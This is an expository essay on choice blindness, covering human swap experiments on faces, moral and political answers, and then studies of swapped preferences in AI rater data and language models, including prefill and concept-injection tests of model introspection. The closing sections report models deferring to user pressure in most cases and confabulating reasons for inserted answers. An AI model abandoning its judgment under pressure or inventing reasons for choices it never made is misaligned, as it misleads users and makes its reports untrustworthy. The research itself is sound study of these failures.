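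Ines could still notice that achievement matters less to her than it used to, even if she is completely wrong about why. A man can realise that he no longer enjoys coffee without knowing the cause. People in the experiments with homes and films largely knew their present priorities, so her main difficulty would probably be remembering her old ones.

Giving up on a career is also very different from choosing stockings or a detergent. Nisbett and Wilson chose matters that people had little stake in, so that pride wouldn't distort the answers, and they looked for situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Ines may have thought about the job offer for weeks and discussed it with friends, who could have pointed out that she used to be more ambitious. But Nisbett and Wilson expect explanations to become more stereotyped as time passes, and values may take years to change.

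A more direct test would be to change how people weigh their options and ask whether they noticed. Morris and colleagues suggest using subtle visual cues to influence people's choices in ways they couldn't easily predict, then asking them how their way of choosing had changed. The researchers haven't run this experiment. Even if people could report the change, it would be a change in how they chose between homes within a single session, which is probably easier to notice than honesty or success slowly coming to matter less.

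## Defending answers one never gave: choice blindness

Nisbett and Wilson could show that shoppers as a group misjudged why they preferred certain stockings, but not which shoppers were wrong. A researcher can detect an individual's error by secretly swapping her choice for the option she rejected and then asking why she chose it. If she cites a feature that only the rejected option has, that feature can't have been her reason for choosing.

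Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, complained that researchers cited Nisbett and Wilson's article without continuing its experiments. They proposed resuming that work by studying choice blindness, the failure to report that one's choice has been swapped for another.

### Faces, jam and tea

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. The experimenter slid the chosen photograph across the table and, for some pairs, asked why they had chosen it. In three of the pairs, he had hidden a card showing the opposite face behind each photograph, and he gave participants the face they had not chosen.

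People noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time. The figure rises to at most 26% if we include cases where people said in an interview afterwards that something had been wrong. People noticed more swaps when they could look for as long as they liked than when they had two or five seconds. But even with unlimited time and faces that looked little alike, they noticed no more than 27% at the time.

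Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations as detailed, emotional and confident as the others. Some people gave reasons that could apply only to the face they had rejected, such as liking dark hair after choosing a blonde woman. Others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as liking her smile when the woman in the photograph they now held looked solemn. This second group hadn't noticed the swap but had evidently kept some memory of what they liked.

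People's explanations for choices they hadn't made sounded like their explanations for choices they had, so Johansson and colleagues raised the possibility that ordinary explanations are confabulated too. The similarity doesn't establish this, because a woman who likes dark hair can truthfully give that as her reason for choosing one face and mistakenly give it for another, and sound the same both times. Later experiments with rental homes also count against the idea, since people described their own priorities better than observers could.

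The trick works on other kinds of choice, and researchers have since tried it on people who rate AI systems' answers. *Choice Blindness* (2006), a dissertation from Lund University in Sweden, describes an experiment in which supermarket shoppers compared two jams and two teas, then sampled their favourite again after the researchers had switched the containers' contents. The shoppers noticed no more than a third of the swaps. Taya, Gupta and colleagues repeated the experiment in Singapore with faces on a computer (*Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, 2014). Their 32 participants noticed 17% of the swaps at the time.

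Few people care which of two strangers is prettier, though, and the choice has no lasting effect on them. Moral opinions are a better test of whether people could overlook a change in what matters to them.

### A questionnaire that reversed itself

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people walking through a park in Sweden to fill in a two-page questionnaire on a clipboard. Each person rated 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). For 81 people the statements were general moral principles, such as that a society should put its citizens' personal integrity before their welfare. The other 79 rated statements about current issues, such as whether governments should monitor email and internet traffic to fight crime and terrorism. Answers about the principles are closer to values, since the principles rank one broad concern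 above another, while answers about the issues express attitudes.

The researchers had printed some of the statements on a slip of paper and lightly glued it over the first page. When a participant folded that page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to a patch of stronger glue there and came off the page. When the participant turned back to the first page, the same ratings appeared beside statements with the opposite meaning. Someone who had completely agreed that governments should be forbidden to monitor email now seemed to have completely agreed that they should be permitted to.

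A researcher asked each person to read aloud three answers, two of which had been reversed, then summed up the position ("so you do agree that...?") and asked for reasons. The table gives the share of reversals that people detected.

| Statements | Detected at once | Mentioned only afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral principles | 33.8% | 10.6% | 44.4% |
| Current issues | 48.6% | 1.4% | 50.0% |

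Participants who noticed a reversal nearly always blamed themselves, saying they must have misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. Participants accepted a little over half of the reversals, but because each person faced two, 69% accepted at least one.

The reversals people accepted were substantial, moving their answers by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale. People were more likely to notice a reversal when they had felt strongly, but they still missed 31.4% of the reversals that turned a 1 into a 9 or a 9 into a 1. People who described their moral opinions as strong in general were no better at noticing reversals than others. Politically active people were more likely to notice a reversal at once if it concerned a current issue than if it concerned a principle.

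The researchers also tested whether people who accepted a reversed answer would drift back to their real opinion as they talked. Three raters who didn't know the original ratings read the transcripts and judged what position each speaker was defending. Their estimates correlated at 0.71 with the false ratings, compared with 0.59 for unaltered answers. Fifty-three percent of participants argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original answer in at least one explanation.

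In some of the pairs, a person could consistently agree with both statements. For example, one principle was that morality ought to be similar in different societies, and its reversal was that it ought to vary. Someone could believe that it should be similar in some respects and vary in others. Agreeing with both is less plausible for the statements about surveillance, yet the researchers found no difference in detection between individual statements.

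Hall and colleagues think this result poses a difficulty for Haidt's view that moral judgements begin as intuitions. Participants' confident arguments for answers they had not given fit his claim that reasons come after the judgement. But if they also had a strong gut feeling about surveillance, the reversed answer should have felt wrong. Perhaps it did, and they trusted the sheet in front of them more than the feeling.

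### From a false answer to a changed opinion

The researchers in the park told everyone about the trick within minutes, so they couldn't see whether anyone's opinion had really changed. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) waited a week. They recruited people at Lund University, with final samples of 140 in the first experiment and 232 in the second.

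Participants used a tablet to mark how far they agreed with 12 political proposals about health care, education and the environment. An experimenter then went through four of the answers with them. The software had moved two of these, picked at random, to the other side of the scale. Half the participants only had to confirm each answer aloud, while the others also had to explain it. Anyone who objected could press a button and mark the scale again. Everyone answered some of the same questions on paper a few minutes later and again about a week later.

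People corrected about half of the false answers (48% in the first experiment and 50% in the second). When they accepted one, their later opinions moved towards it. The table shows the size of that movement on a 100-millimetre scale, calculated by adding the estimates from the researchers' combined analysis of both experiments.

| What people did with the false answer | Shift after a few minutes | Shift after a week |
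|---|---|---|
| Accepted and explained it | 30 mm | 20 mm |
| Accepted and only confirmed it | 20 mm | 11 mm |
| Corrected it, in the group asked to explain | 4 mm | 2 mm |
| Corrected it, in the group asked only to confirm | 3 mm | 2 mm |

After a week, 41% of the accepted answers in the first experiment and 47% in the second were still on the opposite side of the midpoint from the person's original answer. For answers the software hadn't changed, the figures were 12% and 17%.

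However, people weren't randomly assigned to accept or correct a false answer. Those who accepted had been less confident in their original opinion, so their opinions might have shifted anyway. Because the answers to be falsified were chosen at random, it is fairer to compare all the falsified answers, corrected or not, with the untouched ones. After a week, opinions on falsified answers had moved about 5 mm further than the others in the first experiment and 7 mm further in the second. If falsifying an answer had no effect when people corrected it, the shift was roughly 9 and 15 mm for each accepted answer. Comparing accepted with corrected answers directly gives 13 and 14 mm, so weak opinions probably don't account for much of the shift.

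Selection may also explain part of the extra effect of giving reasons. People who had to give reasons corrected more of the false answers (53% against 44% in the first experiment), so those who still accepted them may have been unusually easy to persuade. If the extra people who caught the swap would otherwise not have moved at all, removing them would raise the average shift among the rest from about 17 to 20 mm in the first experiment, measured against corrected answers a few minutes later. The actual shift was about 26 mm, so explaining a false answer seems to have had a real effect, though a smaller one than the raw difference suggests.

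A person who sees an answer that appears to be hers may take it as evidence of what she thinks, much as Bem believed people infer their attitudes from their own behaviour. She would then find reasons for it, and could still draw on them without the false answer when someone asked for her opinion again. The students who wrote essays for Bem and McConnell knew that someone else had chosen the position, whereas participants in the choice-blindness studies thought they were explaining their own.

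One result doesn't fit this sequence so well. In the second experiment, people spent between 36 and 255 seconds giving their reasons, but those who talked longer about the false answers they accepted didn't change their minds more. Perhaps it matters only whether people find a reason at all. Talking time is also a poor measure of how good people find their own arguments.

The researchers also gave participants Shane Frederick's three-question test, which measures whether people check the first answer that comes to mind. Participants who scored higher corrected more of the false answers, but those who were more involved in politics did not. Taya and colleagues had found no such relationship in their experiment with faces.

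### Votes and strangers' faces

An answer falsely attributed to someone can change her opinion on a school reform without changing how she votes. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues tested this shortly before the second round of Argentina's 2015 presidential election (*A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, 2017). They modelled their study on a Swedish one in which false answers had shifted people's voting intentions.

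In Buenos Aires, three trained magicians posed as political researchers and questioned 56 people about 12 political issues. The magicians altered some answers, asked people to explain a few, and then totaled the answers to show each person that they were closer to the candidate they opposed. People noticed 40% of the altered answers they had to explain. No one changed their vote. Some said they felt too strongly to support the other party, and others said the questions had missed what their politics was really about.

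An online version with 3,106 people gave much the same result. Participants accepted 55% of the altered answers, and 5% of participants then changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9% in a control group with unaltered answers. The difference could easily be due to chance.

Government supporters were better at noticing altered answers about social programmes and the distribution of wealth, while opposition supporters were better at noticing those about corruption. These were the subjects on which each side had built its case. Rieznik and colleagues conclude that people are hard to fool about the premises that underpin their political views. The online alteration was also fairly mild, since it always moved the answer to 40 or 60 out of 100, just past the middle of the scale.

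In the Singapore experiment, participants' preferences changed, but the change faded. Participants rated the attractiveness of each face separately, on average about six minutes after choosing. About 16 days later, 25 of the 32 rated the faces again online. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much higher they rated the face they had actually chosen than the other one.

| What happened after the choice | About six minutes later | About 16 days later |
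|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| They explained their real choice | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| They explained the swapped face | 0.38 | 0.55 |

At first, explaining a real choice seemed to strengthen people's preference for the face they had originally chosen, and explaining a false one seemed to weaken it. Even then, people on average preferred their original choice. By the second rating, the differences had disappeared. With only 25 people, the study could have missed a small lasting effect, but there was no sign of one.

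The two results on lasting change may both be right. A person who has argued about whether the state should run schools can remember the arguments a week later and repeat them to a friend. She has much less to say about why she finds one stranger's face nicer than another's, and after two weeks she may look again and like the face she first preferred. Neither experiment varied both the subject and the interval, so this explanation is a guess.

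### Noticing without saying so

So far, people have counted as noticing an alteration only if they said something. Rieznik and colleagues found a hint that people who said nothing may still have registered it. Online participants rated their confidence in each answer before they had the chance to change it. Among the 816 people who left both altered answers alone, 60% were less confident in each of these than in either of their real ones. If confidence had been unrelated to the alteration, about 17% would have been. Part of the difference arises because people are less sure of answers near the middle of the scale. But even among answers from the same part of the scale, average confidence was lower for altered answers than for real ones, at 74 against 80 out of 100.

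They call this "unconscious detection", although some of these people may have noticed consciously and not bothered to press the button. Grassi and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, investigated how often people knowingly stay silent. In two computer experiments at the University of Tübingen in Germany, cameras measured the size of participants' pupils. Pupils widen when a person is surprised, which could reveal a reaction the person doesn't mention.

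In the first experiment, 41 people looked at pairs of colour photographs and guessed which of each pair had scored higher for beauty. In 16 of the 30 rounds they had to explain their choice, and in eight of those the researchers showed them the photograph they had rejected as if they had chosen it. At the end the researchers told them about the swaps, laid out all 30 pairs in a different order and asked them to identify the swapped ones.

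People mentioned 56% of the swaps during the experiment. They later picked out 83% of the swaps they hadn't mentioned, while wrongly picking only about 3% of the pairs that nobody had swapped. The ten people who hadn't mentioned any swaps remembered them as well as everyone else did. Nine of those ten said they had thought the wrong photographs were part of the experiment. Other people had assumed they had pressed the wrong key or that the computer was faulty.

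Participants' pupils widened more after swaps than after real choices, by 0.65 standardised units when they reported the swap and by 0.53 when they identified it only afterwards. The difference between the two increases could be due to chance. This suggests that people who identified the swap only afterwards may have noticed something wrong at the time.

For photographs, this is strong evidence that in most cases of apparent blindness, participants noticed the swap but didn't mention it. Eight of the ten participants who stayed silent also said they had offered reasons for the photographs they hadn't chosen. If they knew this at the time, they were going along with what they took to be the task rather than confabulating.

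The second experiment used black-and-white photographs of women's faces, as many earlier studies had, and the results were less clear. The 23 participants mentioned 60% of the swaps at the time, but minutes later they identified only 29% of those they hadn't mentioned, perhaps because unfamiliar faces are hard to remember. They also wrongly identified about 9% of the other pairs as swapped.

Grassi and colleagues estimate that, across both experiments, people covertly detected about 66% of the swaps they didn't mention. The separate estimates were 83% for photographs and 29% for faces, so the combined figure is a poor guide to how common covert detection would be with a different task.

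The memory test is also indirect. A person who sees both photographs again may recall which one she had to explain, realise that she prefers the other, and infer that they were swapped. She would then give the right answer without having noticed the swap at the time. The researchers acknowledge this possibility. They also swapped half of the choices people had to explain. The 2005 experiment swapped the same proportion, but that came to only three swaps in all, and people who catch one swap tend to look out for the next. On the first swap, only 10 of the 41 people said anything, although 31 identified it later. Some of those 31 may have worked it out only after seeing several more.

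The pupil results also have limits. The experiment with photographs yielded only 16 usable recordings, from 11 people, of swaps that they neither mentioned nor identified later. Their pupils widened by about 0.25 units after these swaps, which could have been chance. With faces, pupils clearly widened after such swaps (by 0.53 units). Grassi and colleagues take this as a sign that people had noticed, but a reaction that never reached awareness would explain it at least as well. Pupils also widen with mental effort, and explaining a choice one didn't make may take more effort even for someone who suspects nothing.

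Pärnamets and colleagues had already found wider pupils on swaps that people accepted, and favored effort as the explanation. In their data, unlike those from Tübingen, pupils widened more when people reported a swap than when they didn't. *Observing and influencing preferences in real time*, a thesis that compares eye movements and pupil size on detected and undetected swaps, treats these measures as objective markers of detection. If reported and unreported swaps do produce different reactions, it is harder to argue that people noticed both equally well.

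A person who explains a swapped answer without complaint could therefore be in any of these positions:

| What has happened | Does she know what she first answered? | Is her explanation confabulated? |
|---|---|---|
| She has lost track of her answer and takes the false one for hers | No | Yes |
| She has a doubt, but trusts the sheet more than her memory | She did, but has given it up | Yes |
| She notices and decides that the other answer is just as good | Yes | Not if she is explaining her new opinion |
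| She notices and says nothing | Yes | No, she is playing along |

Strictly speaking, all four count as choice blindness, but only the first two are failures of self-knowledge.

It is harder to believe that most people in the park were playing along. The researchers gave them several chances to admit a suspicion afterwards, finally demonstrating the trick and asking them directly. Even then, people claimed to have noticed only 1% to 11% more of the reversals. Anyone embarrassed at having defended the opposite view had good reason to say they had been suspicious all along. In Singapore, by contrast, 12 of 32 people reported a swap at the time, and another 12 did so when asked about problems with the task. People evidently keep more to themselves in some experiments than in others.

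The lasting changes in political opinion also count against the idea that participants were merely being polite. Someone who knows that an answer isn't hers has little reason to move towards it on a private questionnaire a week later. Grassi and colleagues suggest that these participants knowingly changed their minds when they saw the other answer and later forgot what they had first thought. This could be true of someone who was nearly indifferent, but she would still have changed a political opinion because of a computer error, which would reflect poorly on her self-knowledge.

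People can also make the opposite mistake. Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *The right face at the wrong place*, found that people who got the outcome they wanted through an incorrect action rejected it with very high confidence, and that this changed their later preferences. Reluctance to complain can't explain these rejections.

### When the experimenter looks unreliable

If people stay silent because they trust the experimenter more than themselves, they should speak up more when the experimenter seems incompetent. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) tested this in three experiments with pairs of faces (*Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*). Each experiment included three swaps.

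In the first, 77 students were choosing faces on a computer when a fake Windows error interrupted some of them. An actor playing a researcher came to help and either fixed the problem confidently or admitted he didn't really know how. On the next swap, 44% of those who had met the unsure researcher pressed a button to report that they had chosen the other card, compared with 11% of those who had met the confident one and 13% of those who had seen no error. By the last swap the difference was no longer clear (30%, 15% and 29%, in the same order).

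In the second experiment, the actor posed as another participant in the waiting room and either praised or criticized the laboratory. Five of the 20 people who heard criticism reported the first swap, compared with none of the 21 who heard praise. In the third, the researchers varied only the welcome message shown to 442 people online. Those who expected less competence again reported the first swap more often, and the effect again soon disappeared.

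Marchant and colleagues suggest that a swap produces a faint and variable sense that something is wrong, and that people speak up only when this sense passes a threshold. Evidence that the experimenter makes mistakes would lower the threshold, so people given such evidence should also report more swaps that never happened. In the waiting-room experiment, they reported one in 2.9% of ordinary rounds, compared with 0.4% for the group that had heard good things.

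Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell a swap from an ordinary round from how willing they are to report one. It measures the ability to tell them apart with *d*′, the difference between the rates of correct and false reports after each is converted into standard deviations on a bell curve. In the waiting-room experiment, people reported 20% of swaps if they had heard bad things and 8% if they had heard good things, with *d*′ at about 1.1 and 1.2 respectively. These figures are rough because there were so few reports, but they suggest that low expectations made people more willing to report a swap without making them better at noticing one.

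In the experiment with the fake error, by contrast, people correctly reported the next swap four times as often when the researcher had seemed to make a mistake as when the researcher had seemed competent, but false reports afterwards were nearly as rare (2.2% against 1.5%). The people who saw the mistake may have started to watch more closely. Even in the conditions that most encouraged people to blame the experimenter, fewer than half reported a given swap.

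Politeness isn't the only reason a participant might need to be fairly sure of a switch before reporting it. A student who thinks highly of the laboratory may sense that something is wrong and conclude that she has misremembered. By the time she explains why she chose the face, she believes that she did, so she isn't hiding anything. Marchant and colleagues' results fit this second position in the table as well as the fourth.

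### Abrupt swaps and slow change

At forty, Ines cares little about success and rates achievement a 3. If a researcher changes that rating to a 6, her answer has been altered but her values are the same. If she instead looks at her real answers from 2015, the 6 she finds there is genuine, and her values have changed since. In both cases the written answer doesn't match what she now thinks, and the experiments show that people can miss such a mismatch and even defend the answer.

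They miss it, however, when they believe the sheet shows their present opinion. When Ines reads a questionnaire dated 2015, she doesn't have to accept the 6 as her current view, and she may even expect it to be out of date. Choice blindness therefore doesn't show that she would overlook her change if she had an accurate record of it. A closer test, which none of these experiments ran, would be to give her the genuine 2015 answers as if she had just written them. If she defended the 6, she would have failed to tell her old priorities from her present ones.

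Swaps are also much more abrupt than drift. In the park, the reversals people accepted had moved their answers by more than half the scale on average, in a few minutes. People might miss smaller changes even more easily. Strandberg, Olson and colleagues (2020) come closest to testing this in *Depolarizing American voters*. Before the 2016 presidential election, they asked people in New York to compare Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump on 12 qualities, such as experience and courage, and secretly moved many of the answers towards the middle instead of reversing them.

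The researchers altered the answers of 69 people, who corrected only 12% of the changes they had to discuss. One man had rated Clinton as far more experienced, placing his mark 94% of the way towards her end of the scale. After the researchers moved it to 59%, he explained that both candidates were experienced in their own fields. When told that their answers were mostly "open-minded", 94% of the group justified that description. Yet they rated the two candidates' overall competence much as a control group did, so the altered answers hadn't made their overall views of the candidates more moderate.

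In an online version with 498 people, participants corrected 41% of the changes. They had been told to check their answers, and a website error is easier to imagine than a change to answers on paper. Given the gap between 12% and 41%, neither figure can be taken as a general measure of how often people miss small changes. Each change was also made all at once. Nobody shifted a person's answer slightly each month to see when she would object, which would imitate drift better.

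People may be harder to fool about the values they care about most. Grassi and colleagues cite an experiment in which children noticed about 85% of swaps between familiar brands of chocolate, and another in which people noticed almost every change to their answers about their own misconduct, such as cheating in an exam. But a strong conviction helps a person catch a swap because the false answer conflicts with it. If the conviction itself weakens over ten years, there may be no conflict to notice at any point.

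The week-long changes in political opinion suggest one way values could drift. Suppose Ines turns down a promotion because she is tired, and colleagues ask her why. She gives a reasonable-sounding answer, that family matters more to her than success, and remembers it the next time she has to choose. Nobody has forged her answer, as in the experiments, but she has treated a decision caused by tiredness as evidence of a value and then found reasons for it. The experiments make this plausible, although they followed people for only a week, and about a third to a half of the shift had faded by then. It would take many such explanations, or some with much longer-lasting effects, to turn a 6 into a 3.

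## Swapped preferences in AI training and in language models

People help train later versions of a chatbot by choosing between two of its answers. If a person can't tell the answer she chose from the one she rejected, her choices may be an unreliable guide to what she wants. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, swapped the chosen and rejected answers on people doing this work, then told language models that they had preferred an answer they had actually rejected.

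### From clicks to a trained model

In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a rater reads a question and two answers and clicks on the better one. The developer uses many thousands of these clicks to train a reward model, a separate model that scores answers. The developer then trains the chatbot to write answers that score highly.

Reward models usually use a formula called the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability. If answer A scores *a* and answer B scores *b*, the chance that a rater prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b*)). Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible, so a choice of A pushes A's score up and B's down. If the data mistakenly record that choice as B, both scores move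 the wrong way.

### Raters and the answers they rejected

Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and had each compare 20 pairs of chatbot answers from a public dataset. For ten of the pairs, Wu then showed participants a single answer, told them they had chosen it as the better one, and asked why. In four of these ten cases, it was the answer they had rejected.

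Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 participants never objected. One question was why people call Lucifer the morning star. A participant chose an answer about the planet Venus, then saw a swapped answer that described Lucifer itself as a planet, and praised it as "specific and accurate".

Wu also sorted the explanations by which answer they drew on, using language models as judges and then checking their decisions.

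| What the explanation drew on | Swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the person objected to the swap | 18 | 9% |
| The answer the person had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| The answer the person had rejected | 42 | 21% |
| Neither in particular ("Good response. I like it") | 71 | 35.5% |

Clear confabulation was therefore less common than one might expect from the 91% of swaps that people didn't report. Only 42 of the 182 explanations they gave for these swaps clearly defended the swapped-in answer. Another 69 described the person's original choice, which was no longer on the screen. Wu attributes these to implicit memory, but some people may have noticed the swap and kept quiet, as many seem to have done in the Tübingen experiments. Nine people who had never objected described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. Someone who writes "Good response. I like it" may also not have read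 the page closely.

The experiment shows that raters failed to catch a swap, but not that anyone swaps the labels in real training data. Wu swapped each choice after the rater clicked, so the original was still on record, and ordinary rating platforms store the click without asking raters to defend it. This failure would matter if something else had corrupted the data and developers were relying on raters to notice. Such corruption is plausible, since Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, that had picked the wrong answer in nearly half of the examples. But someone found that bug by inspecting the data, not by asking raters about their choices.

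More worryingly, the raters chose the same answer as the dataset's earlier raters only 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. But two people with firm preferences can still disagree. To find out whether preferences are unstable, a researcher would have to show the same person the same pair twice, which Wu leaves to future work.

Wu trained two small reward models on data with some labels deliberately swapped. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers halved when about 16% of labels were wrong for one model and 33% for the other. With 10% of labels wrong, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. These results are less alarming than Wu suggests, because random swaps mostly shrink the gaps without reversing them. For example, if 80% of raters prefer A and a fifth of the labels are swapped, 68% of the labels still favour A. Swaps among the closest pairs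 did far more damage. When half of all labels were swapped, leaving pure noise, picking the highest-scoring of 64 answers was no better than picking one at random, although the answers appeared to improve steadily when judged by the reward model's own scores.

### Telling a model that it preferred the other answer

Developers could replace human raters with language models, so Wu tested fifteen models on 200 pairs of answers. Each model chose one answer from each pair and gave its reasons. Wu then replied as if the model had chosen the other answer ("Great, so you preferred Response A") and asked it to elaborate. Wu counted the model's reply as acceptance if it went along with the swap.

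In a second version, the model's first reply gave its choice without reasons. In a third, Wu correctly named the model's choice but said that the other answer was much better and that the model should reconsider.

| What Wu did | How often models accepted the other answer |
|---|---|
| Named the wrong choice, with the model's reasons in view | At most 1.5% in nine models, 4.1% to 33% in six |
| Named the wrong choice, with only the bare choice in view | Clearly more often in four models, still almost never in six |
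| Named the right choice, but pressed for the other | Median of 91.4% across thirteen models |

The largest rise without reasons was in DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, which went from 1.5% to 51.7%. It is the only model behind the "over 50%" in the paper's abstract. (Wu left two models out of the third comparison because a coding error had mixed pressure with a false statement about their choice.)

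Wu concludes that models catch the error through "shallow text matching" rather than by monitoring themselves. This roughly fits the four models that did worse without their reasons, but the letter they had chosen was still in the conversation, and comparing "A" with "B" is very simple text matching. These models may have needed a written argument that contradicted the user's claim before they would correct it. Wu suggests that the six models that stayed near perfect reread the two original answers, but they could also have just read the letter. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and neither requires self-monitoring.

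Text matching does not explain the 91.4%, because in that version Wu told the models the truth about their choice and they had no error to detect. They changed their answer because someone disagreed, which is deference rather than choice blindness. Deferring may be reasonable, since a user's opinion is some evidence about which answer is more useful to that user. But it makes such models poor substitutes for independent raters if anyone can argue with them.

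The comparison with people is also uneven, because Wu's human raters had to remember the answer they had chosen, while the models had the whole conversation in their context. People who could see their original answers would presumably catch most swaps too.

### Standing by an answer because it is one's own

A model's earlier answer can do more than remind it what it chose. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, asked Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, which of two latitudes was right for a given city. They then let it answer again, sometimes with advice from another model whose accuracy they stated. (The adviser was fictitious.)

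Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when its first answer was visible and in 32.5% when the researchers hid it. But when the researchers told Gemma that the first answer had come from a different model, seeing it made no clear difference. Gemma then changed the answer in 33.2% of cases when it was visible and in 31.3% when it was hidden.

Copying doesn't explain this. In an easier task, picking the even number out of two, the researchers sometimes showed Gemma a wrong answer as its own. Gemma changed it 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when they showed its real answer. A false attribution is therefore less persuasive when the model can check the answer. A model can't check a preference between two chatbot replies in the same way, which may partly explain the extra acceptance in some of Wu's models.

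Gemma also overreacted to disagreement. Suppose a model is 80% sure of its answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule, the model should now be 63% sure (0.8 × 0.3 divided by 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) and keep its answer. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma's confidence fell on average 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule implies. A fall that large would leave the model above only 37% sure, so it would switch answers. Advice that agreed with Gemma moved its confidence by about the right amount. This asymmetry makes the median of 91.4% under pressure less surprising, although Wu tested different models on questions without a right answer.

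### A word the model never chose

Researchers can test whether a model uses anything besides the text it is given by changing its internal workings while keeping the text the same. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with Anthropic's Claude models. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, in successive layers. Lindsey recorded the activations when a user asked about a word such as "bread" and subtracted the average for other words, which left a pattern that roughly represents bread. Adding this pattern to the activations while the model processes something unrelated is called concept injection.

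In one experiment, Lindsey gave the model a sentence and asked what word came to mind. He filled in the model's answer himself with a random word, such as "bread", then asked whether it had said that on purpose or by accident. Models typically answered, correctly, that they hadn't meant to say it.

That isn't very impressive, because a random word is usually a strange reply. It is like handing someone a photograph of a teapot instead of the face they chose, which is easier to notice than a different face. In the second half of the experiment, Lindsey repeated the conversation but injected the pattern for "bread" while the model was processing the sentence, before it reached the inserted word. Claude Opus 4.1 then claimed more often that it had meant to say "bread", and made up a reason why the word had come to mind. In one case it withdrew its explanation as too odd.

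Injecting an unrelated word didn't have the same effect, and neither did injecting "bread" after the inserted reply. The conversation contained the same words every time, so text matching can't explain why the answers differed. Opus 4.1 must have used activations from before the reply. Lindsey interprets these as a record of what the model had intended to say. Alternatively, they might have changed how the model understood the sentence, so that "bread" seemed a natural response when the model considered the question afresh. Lindsey accepts a range of possibilities between these two.

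*From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) examined the comparison more closely in Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta. When asked to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, the model has usually chosen one before writing its first word. The researchers started its reply with "Haggis is", let it continue, and then asked it whether someone else had written the opening. Across five subjects, including foods and sports, it gave "yes" a probability of 56% to 99%.

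They then replaced the model's stored activations for the question with those for a question specifically about haggis. The text stayed the same, but the probability of "yes" fell below 1% in four subjects and to 16% in the fifth. They also did the reverse, making the model disown an answer it had written freely, in all eight subjects they tried.

These replacements worked even when the researchers made them after the reply was complete, just before the verdict. Llama therefore seems to compare its answer with its intention only when asked, not while writing. Ross thought that people similarly work out their old opinions when asked rather than recalling them.

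This takes more than matching one piece of text against another, but it isn't memory. A language model computes its activations from the text, so the same words in the same conversation produce the same activations whether the model wrote them or someone inserted them. Because the model has no separate record of having written something, it can only judge whether the words are what it would have written. If its preferences had changed since it gave an answer, it might therefore mistake its own answer for an inserted one, which is roughly the opposite of choice blindness. None of these experiments tested that, since each used a single, unchanged model.

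### False preferences in newer models

A false but believable preference is a better test than a random word. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,527 everyday questions, such as whether the model would choose indie games or blockbuster games, and asked it each one in seven wordings. They kept only the questions it answered the same way every time. This precaution is useful because a model without a steady preference has no preference to recognise.

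They then inserted text favouring the option the model normally rejected. They wrote either the model's private reasoning, the first 25 or so words of its answer, or a complete earlier answer. Afterwards they asked whether any of the text attributed to the model had come from someone else.

Claude Opus 4.5, which is newer than any model Lindsey tested, correctly reported between 9% and 35% of the insertions, depending on the type. It never reported its own text as inserted. The lowest rate was for complete earlier answers, the closest equivalent to the swaps in human experiments. That rate matches the 9% that Wu's raters reported, but the match means little because Wang and colleagues asked about tampering directly and Wu didn't. Only four of the eight models Wang and colleagues studied did better than chance.

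Opus 4.5 often went back to its usual preference without reporting anything wrong, in 28% of cases with a complete false answer and 25% with false reasoning. A model that likes indie games may simply choose them again when asked for a final answer, regardless of the earlier text, so this behavior is not necessarily comparable to covert detection in people. When Opus 4.5 had false opening words to continue, it more often did the reverse, defending the wrong option but reporting the insertion when asked (28%).

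When Wang and colleagues had another model rephrase the inserted reasoning, Claude models reported the insertion much more often but were no more likely to return to their usual preference. Imitating the target model's own style made detection less likely. Whether a model returned to its usual preference depended most on whether the text contradicted that preference. A model that detects a false preference may therefore have noticed that the sentences don't sound like its own, rather than that the opinion is wrong.

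The reported rates also depend on how the question is asked. With the most helpful instructions, Opus 4.5 caught 95% of the false reasoning. Models reported more insertions when warned that someone might insert text, but they also raised more false alarms. In Marchant and colleagues' waiting-room experiment, people with low expectations of the laboratory also raised more false alarms.

### Detecting an injected concept

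Lindsey also tested whether models could detect concept injection. He told them that researchers could inject "thoughts" and asked whether they noticed one. At the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own words. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released Claude models claimed to detect one, though that result is consistent with a false-positive rate of up to about 3%.

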